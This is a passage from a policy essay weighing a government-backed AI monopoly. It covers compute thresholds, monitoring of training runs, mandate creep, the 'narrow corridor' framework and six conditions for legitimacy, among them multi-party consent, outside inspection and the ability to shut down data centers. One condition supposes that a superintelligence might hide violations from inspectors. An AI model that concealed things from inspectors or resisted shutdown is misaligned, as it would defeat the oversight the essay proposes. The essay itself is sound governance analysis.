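The compute limit also has to fall as training methods improve if it is to keep covering the same models. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take only 10^24 in a little over six years. The project would have to either allow models it once considered dangerous or lower its limit until it covered much of the ordinary AI industry, and either choice would differ from what the founders had agreed to.

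Enforcement also requires monitoring more than the dangerous activity itself. Under the draft treaty for Forethought's project, a member with permission for a large training run would have to let overseers verify that it was not training its model to automate AI research. The overseers could not establish this by counting chips. They would have to examine the data, the code and perhaps the researchers' conversations, and judge the purpose of the work, a task the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had hoped to avoid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that AI surveillance could help a regime entrench itself, but could also catch terrorists or people plotting a coup. Its effect depends largely on whether anyone can use it to monitor the monopolist.

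An enforcer may also want the emergency that justifies its power to continue. Da Silva observes that Hobbes's sovereign benefits when subjects keep fearing the state of nature, because they obey in exchange for protection from it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that warnings of extinction from AI help to justify putting control of it in a few hands. The warnings may still be true, since a real danger can be useful to those who guard against it. But this incentive suggests that someone other than the enforcer should decide whether the danger has passed.

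Vague wording makes a mandate easier to stretch. The atomic energy laws treated almost any information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thought of it. In 1979 the government used them to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had based on unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The appeals court in the Anthropic dispute found that a law about supply-chain risk covered a company that had refused a contract term. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing national security law is already enough for the American government to take control of AGI, so officials might not need a new mandate.

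Careful drafting can help. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the bill's July version let a developer challenge an emergency order, first at a hearing where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Congress would receive every order. Federal officials could restrict a leading model because of an imminent catastrophe only through such an order. This would stop them from using a looser law when they could not meet the bill's requirements. They could still use another law if they gave a different reason, as the Pentagon could by citing its supply chain.

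### The narrow corridor

Even a well-drafted limit needs someone strong enough to enforce it. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and neither dominates. Society here means voters, courts, unions, newspapers and anyone else who can make the state back down. They call a state too weak to keep order an Absent Leviathan, and one that society is too weak to restrain a Despotic Leviathan. In the corridor between them, a Shackled Leviathan keeps order and society keeps it in check.

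States and societies both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if their power grows together. Bullock and colleagues describe how industrialization tested this balance. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organize and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted in the early twentieth century with social insurance and collective bargaining.

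Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, toward the all-seeing state or the powerless one that Hammond had described in *AI and Leviathan*. An AI monopoly guards against a powerless state but makes a despotic one more likely, because it gives the state a lot of new power at once. The country would stay in the corridor only if society gained power at about the same time.

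Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human oversight of automated decisions, and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Under a monopoly, courts and legislators would probably also need their own experts and AI systems good enough to check what the monopolist told them, and journalists would need legal protection when they published its mistakes. None of the 2026 bills overrides stronger state laws, so they keep one existing source of resistance. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states may build on.

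It is hard to measure whether a country is in the corridor. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four AI models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, decade by decade. The models put most countries where the book does. But for most countries, changes in the models' scores for state power barely correlated with changes in an expert index, partly because that index measured control of territory, which hardly varies in settled states. A country could therefore leave the corridor while its government's supporters and critics still disagreed about whether it had.

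In Songhori's results, countries made their largest moves during upheavals that strengthened the state, such as the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the American Civil War. The United States stayed in the corridor and Iran did not. A government that created an AI monopoly after a disaster would take a similar risk, at a time when frightened people were least likely to insist on limits.

### Six conditions

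Someone deciding whether to accept a narrow AI monopoly could ask whether it meets six conditions.

1. **The danger is real, and attack beats defense.** This covers premise 2 and part of premise 3. It needs evidence for each danger separately. For software, one test is to give defenders a new model first, as Project Glasswing did, and see whether they can fix serious flaws faster than attackers with a similar model can exploit them. For biology, trials can measure how much a model helps novices with real laboratory work, and drills can measure how long it takes to produce a vaccine. If only biology fails its test, the monopoly should cover only the AI abilities that matter for biology, provided anyone can separate them.

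2. **Lesser measures fail.** This covers premise 1 and the claim in premise 3 that developers cannot restrain themselves. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding standards. That is evidence against relying on promises, but the United States has not yet tried binding standards. Legislators could say in advance what would count as failure, for example a developer that hid a large training run or defied an order to stop one. Near misses should count, because the first complete failure might be the last.

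3. **The mandate has limits and expires.** This answers Locke's objection to rulers with unlimited power, and so supports premise 5. Before signing, governments could pay hostile lawyers to find readings of the text that reach activities it was meant to leave alone. They should also check what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. With smallpox, the holders keep the virus. An AI monopoly would be safer if its exclusive rights ended unless members voted to renew them, with a licensing system ready to take over so that the race did not simply resume.

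4. **Several parties must consent to use.** This makes an AI-enabled coup harder. It also helps with premise 6, because a rival that can veto the use of a system has less reason to attack before the system is finished. Engineers can test the technical part by having one party try to run the system without the others. Whether the parties are independent is a political question, and their past votes against the strongest member are better evidence than the treaty. Forethought's project could give Canada this protection, but not China unless China joined and gained a real veto.

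5. **Outsiders can verify.** Premise 4 says that a monopoly could contain the harm, which outsiders cannot know unless they can inspect both the monopolist and its possible rivals. Inspection also answers the objection that a monopoly leaves fewer people to catch mistakes. Governments could hide violations on purpose and count how many the inspectors found. Inspectors who found all 30 of 30 could be 95% confident of finding at least 90% of similar ones, though a superintelligence might hide things in ways that the people who set the test had not imagined.

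6. **Others can dissolve the monopoly.** This answers the fear of permanent tyranny. Congress could abolish the Atomic Energy Commission because the Commission had no army and no voters. For an AI monopolist, the questions are whether the police, the army or the power grid depend on its systems, and whether anyone outside could shut those systems down and do without them. Outsiders could practice by regularly turning off a data center without the monopolist's help. They would have to repeat the exercise before each larger training run, since a monopolist they can shut down this year might be able to stop them the next.
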